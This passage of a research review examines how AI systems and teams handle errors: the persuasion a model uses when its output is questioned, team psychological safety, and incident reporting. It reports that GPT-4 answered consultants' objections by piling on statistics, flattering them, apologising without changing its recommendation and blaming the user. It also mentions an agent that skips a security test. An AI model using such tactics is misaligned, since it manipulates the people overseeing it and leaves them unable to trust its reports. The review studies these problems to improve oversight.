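A model can also mislead the person who objects by defending its mistake. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Warwick, in which Boston Consulting Group consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants and classified the model's persuasion tactics when consultants questioned its output.

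The model's replies escalated in three stages. When consultants first asked for clarification or justification, it produced more statistics and other material to support its original conclusion. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of tactics, including claims about its credibility and talk of what "we" were doing together. It sometimes blamed the consultant, apologising for "the confusion" and then remarking that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

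In the second stage, the model apologised and defended itself at the same time. A consultant who took "You are correct in your assessment" as a concession would have been mistaken, because the model had not changed its recommendation. A count of how often a system apologises would not show whether it also defended itself.

The number of consultants in the study is not entirely clear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244. The figure of 72 may count only those who tried to validate the model's answers.

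Stephen Downes objects that the study used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and that current models may respond differently. He also objects that the task may have no correct answer, in which case the model was not necessarily wrong to stand by its recommendation. He remarks that a business student might also defend their approach against a professor's judgment. The second objection is more serious for oversight, because a system that gives way whenever someone challenges it is no better than one that never does. To show that defence does harm, a study needs questions with known answers, so that it can count how often the model talks people out of a correct objection.

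The findings that Walsh reports also concern the model's replies more than their effect. They show that the replies escalated, but not how many consultants gave in. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, suggests that people may accept an output because the model has persuaded them or worn them down. That is plausible, since in Jones and colleagues' experiment, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer was about as persuasive as a reliable one unless people learned the right answer afterwards.

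Regardless of that number, the researchers recommend that people check facts outside the chat and ask the model for neutral, academic answers instead of confident stories. They also suggest that organisations run separate "judge agents", AI systems that criticise another system's output. A judge agent does not need to persuade the user, but it may make the same mistakes as the first model.

### What a useful reply contains

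In a useful reply, the AI tells the overseer whether the objection is right, what evidence settles it, what else the error affects and what has changed. The replies below are invented.

| Part | When the objection is right | When the objection is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "You're right. This patient's summary should not list diabetes." | "I still read the dose as 50 mg." |
| Evidence | "The hospital's letter gives one diagnosis, tonsillitis. Here is the page." | "The medication list on page 2 says 50 mg. The 5 mg on page 1 is last year's dose." |
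| What else it affects | "The eye screening list also has this diagnosis. I have not checked other records." | "Changing the dose would also change the repeat prescription." |
| What has changed | "I have drafted a corrected summary for you to approve. The tool itself is the same and could do this again." | "I have changed nothing." |

An AI system should first say whether it made an error, and keep that separate from any apology, so that nobody mistakes politeness for agreement. A short apology does no harm, and sometimes people want one. In *Who's Sorry Now*, participants preferred an apology that acknowledged their feelings when the chatbot had shown bias. An apology should not delay the correction or make the fault sound minor.

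A model defending its answer should offer evidence that lets the overseer settle the matter without trusting the model. A working link to the original page is better than a quotation, which the model might have invented, and both are better than a longer argument. If the model has no evidence beyond its first answer, it should say that it cannot settle the question and name someone who can.

Ordinary software is better suited than the model to filling in the last two parts. A program can find every record that contains the mistaken diagnosis and show which version of the summary is now in use. This would have helped when the summariser saved the wrong version of Annie's summary. Any statement that a fault has been fixed should come from the developer's records, with the date of the repair and the error rate since. Until such a record exists, the reply should say that the fault remains.

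To test these replies, researchers have to track how closely people check the system's answers after the correction. They could give one group a system whose fault has been repaired and another group the same system with the fault still present. Both systems would reply truthfully. If the replies work, the first group should check less than the second. If checking falls equally in both groups, the replies are restoring trust whether or not the fault has been repaired.

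## Whether an AI's admissions make people in a team speak up

In most of the experiments, one person checked an AI system's output and decided alone what to do. In a clinic or an engineering team, someone who spots an error often has to tell a colleague, who may be more senior and may already have approved the output. Many people keep quiet. Research on human teams suggests that people speak up more when their leaders admit failings, so an AI system's admissions might help too. Robots that admitted mistakes made teams livelier, but the experiments did not test whether those teams caught more errors.

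### Teams whose leaders admit their failings

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture company. The members rated how well statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" described their team. They also rated its *learning behaviour*, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Managers who received each team's work rated the team separately.

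Members of psychologically safer teams reported much more learning behaviour (a correlation of 0.80). The correlation was 0.60 when the outside managers rated the behaviour, and this figure is more trustworthy because people who like their team may rate everything about it highly. The managers also rated safer teams' work more highly (a correlation of 0.47), and Edmondson's analysis suggests that these teams did better because they learned more.

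The survey provides weaker evidence about what leaders should do. Teams felt safer when their leader coached them, but this link was only borderline significant (p = 0.06) after Edmondson controlled for the team's resources, information and rewards. One help-desk team stayed troubled despite its leader's coaching efforts, and a product development team debated freely under a passive leader. Edmondson argues that leaders who take risks such as admitting mistakes show that nobody gets punished for them, but the survey measured coaching, not admissions. A single survey also can't show whether safety leads to talk about errors or the other way round.

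Coutifaris and Grant (2022), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, tested leaders' openness more directly. They randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not. In interviews two years later, leaders and employees explained the difference. Leaders who asked for feedback often became defensive or did not act on it, and the openness faded. Leaders who shared criticism publicly committed to keep doing so, and their staff began to do the same. Sharing criticism did not damage the leaders' reputation for competence.

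This is the best evidence here that a leader's openness causes others to feel safer. However, the study measured how safe people felt, not how many errors they raised. The leaders also repeated what others had said about them, which differs a little from admitting a mistake nobody had noticed.

### What a leader's admission tells the team

Beasley, in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?*, a summary of that research, describes the leader's openness as a signal that it is safe to speak up. A small invented calculation shows how such a signal works. Suppose half of all managers punish people who raise errors, and a new employee does not know which kind of manager they have. In a given month, 10% of the managers who punish admit a mistake of their own in front of staff, and 40% of the others do. After hearing an admission, the employee can estimate the chance that this manager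 punishes people:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 20%

The estimate falls from 50% to 20% because managers who treat errors as a disgrace rarely admit their own. The manager who admits an error is also the person whose reaction the employee fears.

An employee can't learn which kind of manager they have from an AI system's admission, because the system apologises equally often under both kinds. The employee's estimate therefore stays at 50%. If an AI's admissions encourage people to speak up, they must do so in some other way, perhaps by setting an example or making the mood more relaxed.

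### A robot that admitted mistakes and told jokes

In the Yale study *The Ripple Effects of Vulnerability*, Sebo, Traeger and colleagues (2018) put a small humanoid robot called Echo on teams with three people, most of them strangers to one another. The 35 teams (105 people) each played 30 rounds of a tablet game. Each of the four players built a quarter of a railway, and if one section failed, the whole team failed the round. Players saw only their own result, so they could keep quiet about a failure. To make failure embarrassing, the experimenters said that children played the game easily and told the teams to aim for a high-score board.

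They had rigged the game. Every player, including Echo, failed twice, and every team completed exactly 22 rounds.

In 18 teams, Echo ended each round with a remark that the researchers call vulnerable. It might admit a mistake ("Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round"), express doubt about its abilities, tell a joke about a train that chews gum, or tell a story about its soccer team's undefeated season. In the other 17 teams, it stated neutral facts, such as how many rounds remained, and never admitted a mistake. The researchers then coded videos of the failed rounds. Except in its last row, the table shows how often people did something when they had the chance.

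| | Vulnerable robot | Neutral robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained their own mistake | 71% | 51% | 0.039 |
| Consoled a teammate | 20% | 13% | 0.039 |
| Laughed together | 31% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Admitted their own failure | 87% | 87% | 0.617 |
| Apologised | 14% | 14% | 0.657 |
| Blamed the person who had failed | 6% | 12% | 0.172 |
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 5.62 | 5.53 | 0.496 |

People did not admit failure more often, as they should have if they were copying the robot's example, but 87% already did so with the neutral robot, which left little room for an increase. They did explain their failures more, typically by saying that the game had not supplied the right pieces, which was true. In a real team, explanations like that help others find the cause, but they also shift blame away from the speaker.

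The psychological safety scores barely differed. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire suits established workplace teams better than people who have just met. That may be right, but the questionnaire was also the experiment's most direct measure of the change the theory predicts.

The three significant differences may not be reliable either. The researchers compared 16 behaviours between teammates without correcting for the number of comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16. They also report the same odds ratio (3.085) and p-value for explaining and consoling, even though the raw differences are not similar, so one pair of figures may be a copying error.

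### A livelier team

The vulnerable robot may have looked good only because the neutral one made people tense. One participant complained that its running count of rounds and mistakes "really stressed me out". Traeger, Sebo and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, addressed this by adding a robot that said nothing at the end of a round. They used the same game and report on 153 people in 51 groups.

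Each person talked for an average of 254 seconds over the whole game with the vulnerable robot, 124 with the neutral robot and 120 with the silent one, so the neutral robot hadn't suppressed conversation. Most of the additional talk with the vulnerable robot was between the humans, who responded to one another more and more as the game went on. They described their groups as more fun and more positive than people with the other robots did, but no more supportive.

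Oversight also depends on whether the quietest member of a team gets to speak. Teams divided talking time more evenly with the vulnerable robot than with the silent one, but they divided it just as evenly with the neutral robot, so any robot that talked seems to have been enough to even out the conversation.

More conversation gives people more chances to mention a problem, but the researchers counted seconds of talk, not objections. People couldn't catch the robot's errors in either experiment because they couldn't see its section of the railway, and speaking up couldn't have improved the results, which were fixed. For someone designing an AI system's admissions, the main gap in this evidence is that the robot also told jokes and stories, so a robot that only told jokes might have had the same effect.

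A robot's social behaviour can also displace people's own. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* (2020), Sebo, Dong and colleagues compared 39 groups in which two people worked with a robot before a third person joined them. In some groups, the robot praised people's ideas by name and made encouraging noises. The newcomer spoke more after the robot's praise, but the original pair made fewer encouraging noises to the newcomer than pairs whose robot offered no support. Nobody in this experiment admitted a mistake, but people may similarly feel less need to describe their own part in a failure if an AI system always takes the blame first.

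### AI teammates that encourage or disagree

An AI teammate's manner can change how safe people feel, and may more easily make them feel less safe than more safe. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) assigned 905 people to online groups of three. Some groups were all human, while others included one or two AI agents posing as people. The agents were either supportive, often encouraging and agreeing with others, or contrarian, questioning and disagreeing with them. Each group spent ten minutes discussing a survival problem, an ethical dilemma or a film plot. The researchers did not mention the agents beforehand, and people identified only 31% of the agents as AI.

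People who had one human and one contrarian AI teammate rated their group's psychological safety 0.67 standard deviations lower than people in all-human groups did. With a supportive agent, the estimated rise of 0.15 was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about −0.14 to 0.45, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Supportive agents improved the quality of the discussion and contrarian agents made it worse, according to raters who did not know which groups included AI.

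On the survival problem, though, people improved their own answers by about 0.85 standard deviations more after a discussion with a contrarian agent and one other person than after a discussion with two other people. The groups with the agent felt less safe but got closer to the experts' answer. This result appeared in one of the three tasks, but it is a good reason to count errors directly rather than rely on a psychological safety score.

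Yan and colleagues didn't test an agent that admitted its mistakes. Their participants also mostly believed they were dealing with people, and people may feel less judged when the teammate who disagrees with them is known to be a machine. Still, an AI system that argues back whenever someone objects could plausibly discourage the next person from objecting, especially if others are watching.

### Using a machine's data to challenge a colleague

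People may find it easier to object when they can point to something a machine has shown them. Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in *Human-AI teaming*, a study of 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss hospital, who worked in 45 teams of four to diagnose and treat a simulated patient in a life-threatening condition. The AI agent was a ventilator that continuously adapted to the patient's breathing and gave no indication that it could be wrong. Observers recorded each time someone consulted the ventilator's data, asked a colleague for information or voiced a doubt about what others were saying or doing.

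In the 22 better-performing teams, people voiced doubts immediately after consulting the ventilator far more often than chance would predict (z = 5.09; scores beyond ±1.96 are significant). The other 23 teams showed no clear pattern (z = 0.87). People voiced doubts less often than expected immediately after asking a colleague for information, a result that was significant in the better-performing teams (z = −2.06) and just short of significance in the others (z = −1.92).

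Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people feel less exposed when the information comes from a machine. Saying "look at the ventilator" is less risky than saying "I think you're wrong". But the study was observational, and good teams may just be better at interpreting a ventilator. The analysis also considered only the very next action, and a question to a colleague is normally followed by an answer, which leaves little room for someone to voice a doubt. Overall, the better teams didn't voice significantly more doubts than the others (5.7 versus 4.7 per 20 minutes).

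These clinicians were using the machine's data to challenge a colleague's opinion, and the researchers did not count objections to the machine. Had the ventilator's data been wrong, the same habit would have made the team more likely to accept the error. A hedge from the machine might instead give people a pretext for questioning it.

An AI's admissions can help people speak up, but Bienefeld and colleagues warn that if people "hide behind the technology", the team may miss doubts that come from their own knowledge. For example, a nurse who objects only when the AI has expressed uncertainty won't question the errors it states confidently.

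### Fear of managers and of looking incompetent

According to research that Bienefeld and colleagues summarise, people hesitate to speak up because they doubt their own knowledge, fear embarrassment and don't want to cause conflict. Edmondson adds that admitting an error or asking for help can make someone look incompetent to the people who decide on pay and promotion. These fears are about other people's reactions, not the AI system's, so its admission can reduce them only if it changes what other people are likely to think or do, as the following invented examples illustrate.

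| What a reviewer may fear | What the AI's admission might change |
|---|---|
| "I'll look foolish if I'm wrong." | A doubt about the same item supports the objection. An objection to anything else may look weaker, because even the AI did not doubt it. |
| "My manager chose this system." | Very little. The manager may still hear a complaint about the system as a complaint about the choice. |
| "I approved this output." | It may make things worse, because the records show that the AI gave a warning and the reviewer ignored it. |
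| "I'll hold everyone up." | A suggested check can make the objection quick to settle. |

The third fear deserves more attention from designers. Suppose an AI system marks a drug dose as doubtful and a nurse approves it during a busy shift. If the nurse later realises that the dose was wrong, the system's warning is evidence against them. Without it, they could have said that nothing looked unusual. An accurate warning may help people notice errors, but it may also give them a reason to hide the ones they let through.

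Staff can learn about their manager from how the manager reacts when an AI system admits an error. A bad reaction tells them more than a good one, because even a manager who punishes people can easily forgive a machine. Suppose 90% of tolerant managers and 70% of punishing ones stay calm when the AI admits an error. In the earlier calculation, a calm reaction would lower the employee's estimate of the chance that the manager punishes people from 50% to just 44%, while an angry "Who let this through?" would raise it to 75%.

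In *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, Seth and Edmondson (2026) also focus their advice on leaders. They argue that AI errors create "trust ambiguity", in which people lose confidence in the AI's output and in their own judgment. Human colleagues can usually work out together what went wrong and who was responsible, but an opaque system makes this harder. Seth and Edmondson advise leaders to treat the adoption of AI as something the team has to learn, encourage experiments, show their own fallibility and curiosity, and agree on how the team will handle failures.

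This is advice for managers, not an experiment, but it is consistent with the evidence. Coutifaris and Grant's field experiment supports admissions by leaders, and none of the robot or AI experiments shows that a machine's admissions can replace them. If Seth and Edmondson are right about people's confidence in themselves, an AI's admission could even make some people quieter, because someone who had accepted the wrong answer may conclude that they are bad at checking.

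### What a team leader can do after an AI admits an error

Suppose a coding agent reports that it skipped a security test, after a developer has approved the change. The team's leader should first have someone check the report, because AI systems sometimes admit to errors they did not make. If the report is true, the leader can admit their own part by saying, "I approved last week's release without opening the test log either." The AI's error gives the leader a natural occasion to admit a mistake to people they have power over. The leader's statement must also be true, since staff who catch a leader inventing a mistake will trust the next admission less.

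The leader should then ask a question that people can answer without accusing anyone. "Which of this week's changes did you feel unsure about?" is easier to answer than "Does anyone have concerns?" because it implies that everyone had some doubts. Junior staff should answer before senior staff, and before the leader shows them the AI's list of doubts, so that they don't just repeat that list.

Coutifaris and Grant's results suggest that asking a team for its doubts achieves little if the leader then does nothing about them. At the next meeting, the leader should report what happened to each doubt, including the groundless ones. Someone whose objection was wrong has still done what the leader asked, and the others will notice whether the leader seems grateful or annoyed. For the same reason, the leader shouldn't use the AI's warning to show that the developer should have known better. If the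 developer had no time to read the warning, the leader needs to find that out.

One good meeting probably won't be enough. Beasley quotes Coutifaris and Grant's suggestion of "regular vulnerability meetings", in which leaders share their performance reviews and development goals. A team that works with AI could use part of such a meeting to discuss an output the leader wrongly accepted.

Some people will never object in a team meeting, so private conversations matter too. In a randomised trial at a global healthcare company, Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, 2025) encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings with employees. Meetings about employees' psychological needs raised psychological safety. Meetings about getting tasks done did so only in teams where safety was already moderate. The trial did not concern AI, but it suggests that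 a manager may learn more by asking employees what makes it hard to object than by going through the AI system's latest errors with them.

### Testing whether people object more

A team can fail to raise an error because nobody noticed it or because someone noticed and kept quiet. Researchers need to separate the two:

errors raised = errors present × share noticed × share of noticed errors that someone mentions

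If a team raises more objections when an AI admits it can be wrong, the count alone doesn't show whether people became readier to speak up or only noticed more errors. In a hypothetical example, teams review work that contains 100 planted errors. Without admissions from the AI, they notice 40 and mention 20. With admissions, they mention 28. If they still noticed 40, the share they mentioned rose from 50% to 70%, so they became readier to speak up. If they noticed 56, they still mentioned half, so the admissions only made them more alert.

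Researchers can find out what people noticed by having each person privately mark doubtful items before the team talks. Marking items may make people more attentive than usual, so every group has to do it.

The test should compare the AI's admission with the leader's. In half the teams, the AI would admit an early error in its own words. The other teams would get the same facts from an impersonal notice, so that all the teams knew equally much about the error. In each group, half the leaders, chosen at random, would admit to having missed something. The AI should not tell jokes or stories, because it would then be impossible to know whether those or the admission had worked. The Yale teams had no boss to be afraid of, so the leaders in this test should have real authority over their teams.

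The researchers would then plant more errors in new AI output, in a colleague's work and in AI output that the leader has already approved. Errors in approved output are the hardest to mention and show most clearly whether people have become less afraid. The material also needs plenty of correct work, so that the researchers can measure how often teams object needlessly.

By the formula used earlier, researchers need about 90 noticed errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share that team members mention. If each team notices six errors and the correlation within a team is 0.2, the number doubles to 180, or 30 teams per group. Comparing all four groups would take 120 teams. The first Yale experiment had 17 or 18 teams per group. An employer with only a few teams could introduce the admissions in one team after another, in random order, and compare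 each team before and after.

A questionnaire on psychological safety is useful alongside other measures but makes a poor main result. In *Exploring psychological safety in healthcare teams to inform the development of interventions*, O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020) surveyed four hospital teams and found high scores. Members of one team gave an average rating of 6.7 out of 7 for how safe they felt with their leader. But when the researchers observed meetings and interviewed 31 people, they found that people sometimes stayed silent and felt less safe in some situations. Staff had filled in the questionnaire straight after a meeting, in the same room as their colleagues, which may have encouraged higher ratings.

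Researchers should repeat the count months later, since the benefit of asking for feedback faded within a year in Coutifaris and Grant's experiment. They should also record who objects, because if only senior staff raise more errors, the admissions have not helped the people with the most to fear from speaking up.

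## Whether people report AI errors to those who can fix them

A team can catch an AI system's error, discuss it openly and correct it, but see it again the next day because nobody told the people who could fix the system. The experiments on hedges, fault reports and apologies measured what people accepted, checked or corrected, but not how often they formally reported errors. How an AI's admission affects reporting therefore has to be inferred from research on hospitals, aviation and office work.

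### Fixing the error and moving on

For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) spent 239 hours watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they had chosen for their excellent nursing. The nurses encountered 166 problems, such as missing supplies or wrong information, and 28 errors. For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. Only 7% of responses brought the problem to the attention of anyone who might prevent a repeat, even though the researchers counted brief mentions. One nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, and told the researchers that "working around problems is just part of my job".

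Most of these were obstacles that the nurses had not caused, which people find less embarrassing to mention than mistakes, so errors may be reported even less often. UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion article, similarly describes an employee who asks a chatbot to draft a message about someone's performance, notices that it has invented a company policy, rewrites the message and tells no one.

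A user who doesn't report an AI error may be making a reasonable choice for herself. Suppose a fault wastes 5 minutes a month, or an hour a year, for each person who encounters it, and a report takes 10 minutes to write. If one report in ten leads to a repair, she can expect a report to save her 6 minutes over the year, which is less time than it takes to write. But if 20 people encounter the same fault, the expected saving is 120 minutes, so the organisation gains from the report even though she loses time by writing it. If a report took 30 seconds, she would break even if only one in 120 led to a repair.

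An AI's admission of error could make users more or less likely to report the error. If the AI describes the fault precisely, the user has most of the information needed for an incident form, so reporting takes less time. But a user who reads "You're right, I've corrected that" may wrongly assume that the matter is closed or that the system has learned from the correction.

### How much goes unreported, and why

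Hospitals have had reporting systems for decades and still miss many cases of patient harm. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), examined whether hospitals had recorded harm that the inspector general's reviewers had already found. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 299 of 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018 had suffered harm, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events. Hospitals had not recorded 49% of the 266 in any incident or surveillance system, often because staff did not think the event counted as harm. Some of the harm did not come from mistakes, so the figure is not a rate of unreported errors.

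Hospitals investigated few of the patient harm events they recorded, and made improvements after even fewer. Of the 94 events they had clearly recorded, they were required to report 15 to outside authorities but reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. A report about an AI system can likewise reach a manager but never the developer.

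*Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors* (Aljabari and Kadhim, 2021) reviewed 30 studies of why hospital staff don't report errors. Fear of the consequences, especially blame, was a significant barrier in 19 of them. Lack of feedback and the climate at work each appeared in eight, uncertainty about what counts as an error in six, and lack of time in five. The studies relied on questionnaires and interviews, so they show what staff believe stops them from reporting. In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77% of staff had filed no incident report in the past year. About three in ten said lack of feedback put them off, and about as many blamed long and complicated forms.

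A survey by Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, suggests that fear also keeps people from reporting AI errors. According to HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of employees had seen AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns.

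HRreview describes the survey's sample as British, but Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) says it covered 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Australia. The employees were all non-technical staff who already used AI, according to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), which also promotes the company's own platform as a remedy for poor governance. The survey measured how safe people felt, so the figures give an employer a reason to ask its own staff but don't show how many AI errors go unreported.

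Some employees can't report an AI's error without revealing that they used AI. UNLEASH cites a 2025 survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 57% of employees had concealed their use of AI. An employee who has pasted a customer's details into a banned chatbot has little reason to report that the chatbot got them wrong.

### Why the number of reports misleads

Because so many errors go unreported, a change in the number of reports may come more from people's willingness to report than from the number of errors. Edmondson ran into this problem in a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She expected units with better leadership to have fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators read patients' charts, visited the units every day and collected confidential reports. They detected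 between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, and the rate was higher in units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74).

Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-led units were more willing to disclose errors and did not necessarily make more of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. If the better-led units had simply made more errors, the charts should have shown a similar pattern. With only eight units, however, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance.

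A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates, provided better support by ranking the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. With one exception, the ranking closely matched the error rates. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Edmondson acknowledges that the study could not separate errors made from errors detected, so it does not show that open units are safer.

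The same difficulty would arise with an AI system. In this invented example, an organisation improves its AI tool and, in the same month, makes errors easier to report. For simplicity, each report describes a different, real error.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI made | 100 | 80 |
| Errors people reported | 20 | 40 |
| Share of errors reported | 20% | 50% |
| Errors found by auditing a random half of the outputs | 50 | 40 |
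| Errors in that half that people had reported | 10 | 20 |

A manager who saw only the second row would think the tool had become twice as bad, even though errors had fallen by a fifth. With the audit, the manager could estimate the total number of errors by doubling the number found in the audit, and estimate the reporting rate from the share of those errors that people had already reported. Real samples would give less exact estimates, and auditors miss errors too, but even a rough estimate of the reporting rate makes the reports much easier to interpret.

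When an AI apologises well, its developer can more easily mistake a fall in error reports for a fall in errors. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a month, and users catch 40 and report half of those, which produces 20 reports. The developer then trains it to admit faults and offer corrections. The admissions help users catch 60 of the 100 errors, but users report only a fifth of those because the correction seems to settle the matter. Reports fall to 12, and the developer may conclude that the model itself has improved, even though it still makes 100 errors a month.

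An organisation should therefore never set a target for fewer reports, because the easiest way to reach it would be to frighten people out of reporting. A sudden drop in reports while AI use is rising is a reason to audit, as UNLEASH also suggests.

### Limited immunity in aviation

American aviation addresses the fear of punishment by having the space agency NASA collect reports of safety incidents from pilots and others. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that could punish those who report. The FAA set up the system after the investigation of a 1974 airline crash showed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information.

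NASA (2021) quotes the FAA as saying that it treats a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude". The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their certificate. According to NASA, this protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot files the report within 10 days, and the pilot has had no finding of a violation in the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, crimes or events that show a lack of competence. NASA also removes names from reports. According to an FAA circular, each form has an identification strip, which NASA uses if it needs to ask a question and then returns to the reporter without keeping a copy, except in cases of accident or crime.

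According to the pilots' association AOPA, pilots often file reports to get this protection. That suggests the incentive works, although it is not a controlled test. The incentive also affects which events people report, because a pilot who may have broken a rule gains more from filing than one who only noticed a badly placed sign. The reports therefore provide a lot of information about what causes events, but they are a poor measure of how often those events happen.

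An employer could make a similar promise to people who oversee AI. For example, a doctor who approved a summary with the wrong dose would not be disciplined for the approval if they reported it within 10 days of finding out, unless they had acted deliberately. The promise matters more when the AI's warning about the dose is on record. It should also cover people who reveal minor breaches of the rules on using AI, or the employer will not hear about errors made by the tools it knows least about. Aviation's promise excludes accidents, and an employer may likewise need a separate investigation when a patient is harmed. The employer can't promise immunity from the law or from a professional regulator.

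### Ease, feedback and visible action

Hospitals have tried several ways to get more reports, usually all at once. In *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, a hospital introduced four measures for its trainee pediatricians, one after another, over 30 months.

| Measure added | Average reports a month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| More education about reporting | 5.8 |
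| Involvement of the organisation's leaders | 8.8 |
| Feedback to the doctor who reported | 12.3 |
| Payment | 16.6 |

*Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents* credits feedback with the most significant increase, particularly when doctors learned that their report had led to a change, but the averages rose most after education. The differences between one step and the next were not statistically significant, and each measure was added to the ones before it, so the results make a good case for the whole package but not for any single part. An increase in reports also doesn't mean the reports are better, and payment in particular might encourage people to report trivial things.

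The review *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents* describes a similar package at two regional hospitals in Australia. The package combined education, a choice of ways to report, changes in how the hospitals handled reports, and better feedback. Together, these significantly increased reporting by both nurses and doctors.

Hospitals can also collect more reports than they can use. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues note in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (2025) that a hospital typically receives thousands a year, many of them about similar, low-risk events. In earlier studies, only 32% to 65% of reports contained anything useful about the causes. Hospitals have concentrated on collecting and classifying reports, while other industries aim to investigate them, act quickly and tell staff what happened.

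Seferian and colleagues propose instead collecting fewer reports and doing more with them. The nurses on a unit help choose one kind of medication error, report every case of it for about three months and learn to describe what led up to it. A small team then interviews staff, plans a remedy with the unit's leaders and tells the nurses what it found. A pilot on one unit showed that busy nurses could fit this into their work and liked it, but it did not show that the approach reduced errors. A randomised trial in 20 units was under way when the paper was published.

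The approach would suit AI tools because they tend to repeat their mistakes. For one month, a clinic could ask staff to report every diagnosis that appears in an AI summary but not in the original letter. Such a narrow request also makes clear what counts as an error, which puzzled staff in both the American hospitals and the studies that Aljabari and Kadhim reviewed.

### When the AI gets the blame

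People may also fail to report an AI's error because they don't think dealing with it is their job. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), tested whether a label can have this effect. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. About 23% worked for organisations that listed AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts, as if they were staff.

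In the experiment, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five budget documents or job descriptions that contained planted errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had written them. The documents were the same in each case. Afterwards, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

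Across the 813 managers in the analysis, calling the AI an employee had no significant effect on any main outcome, but it did have effects among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

| Managers in organisations with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of review (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of planted errors found | 37% | −7 points |
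| Asked for another review when asking could cost them money | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility given to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

Accuracy fell by about 16%. Wiles and colleagues think that managers using a tool feel responsible for the result, as they would with a spreadsheet, while managers with an AI employee feel that they are supervising someone else's work. But nobody can discipline or retrain ALEX-3 as they could a person, so blaming it has no consequences. Managers did not show the same pattern when the drafts supposedly came from the human Alex.

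This evidence is suggestive and covers a minority of workplaces. If the subgroup made up 23% of the final sample, there were only about 60 such managers per label. They may differ from other managers in ways unrelated to the chart, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the sample by AI use, industry or company size. The shift in responsibility is the least certain result, because its difference from the shift in other organisations was significant only at the 10% level. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors without mentioning that this applied only to the subgroup.

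In *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described the requests for another review as "passing the buck". That is a little harsh, because the experiment paid managers for asking if they had found fewer than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they had found most. In the subgroup, managers with the AI employee made the right choice more often than managers with the tool. They did worse work, but they seem to have had some idea that it needed another review.

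The experiment did not include an AI that admitted mistakes, and a request for another review is not an incident report. Still, a first-person apology presents the system as someone who can take the blame. Krass recounts in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that staff at one organisation had named their agent Kevin and, when something went wrong, asked "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The agent can produce an answer, but only a person can change its instructions or stop using it. For that reason, the impersonal form, "This summary contains an error", may be safer in a fault report, although first-person wording seemed to work better for hedges. Nobody has tested whether the wording affects who reports errors.

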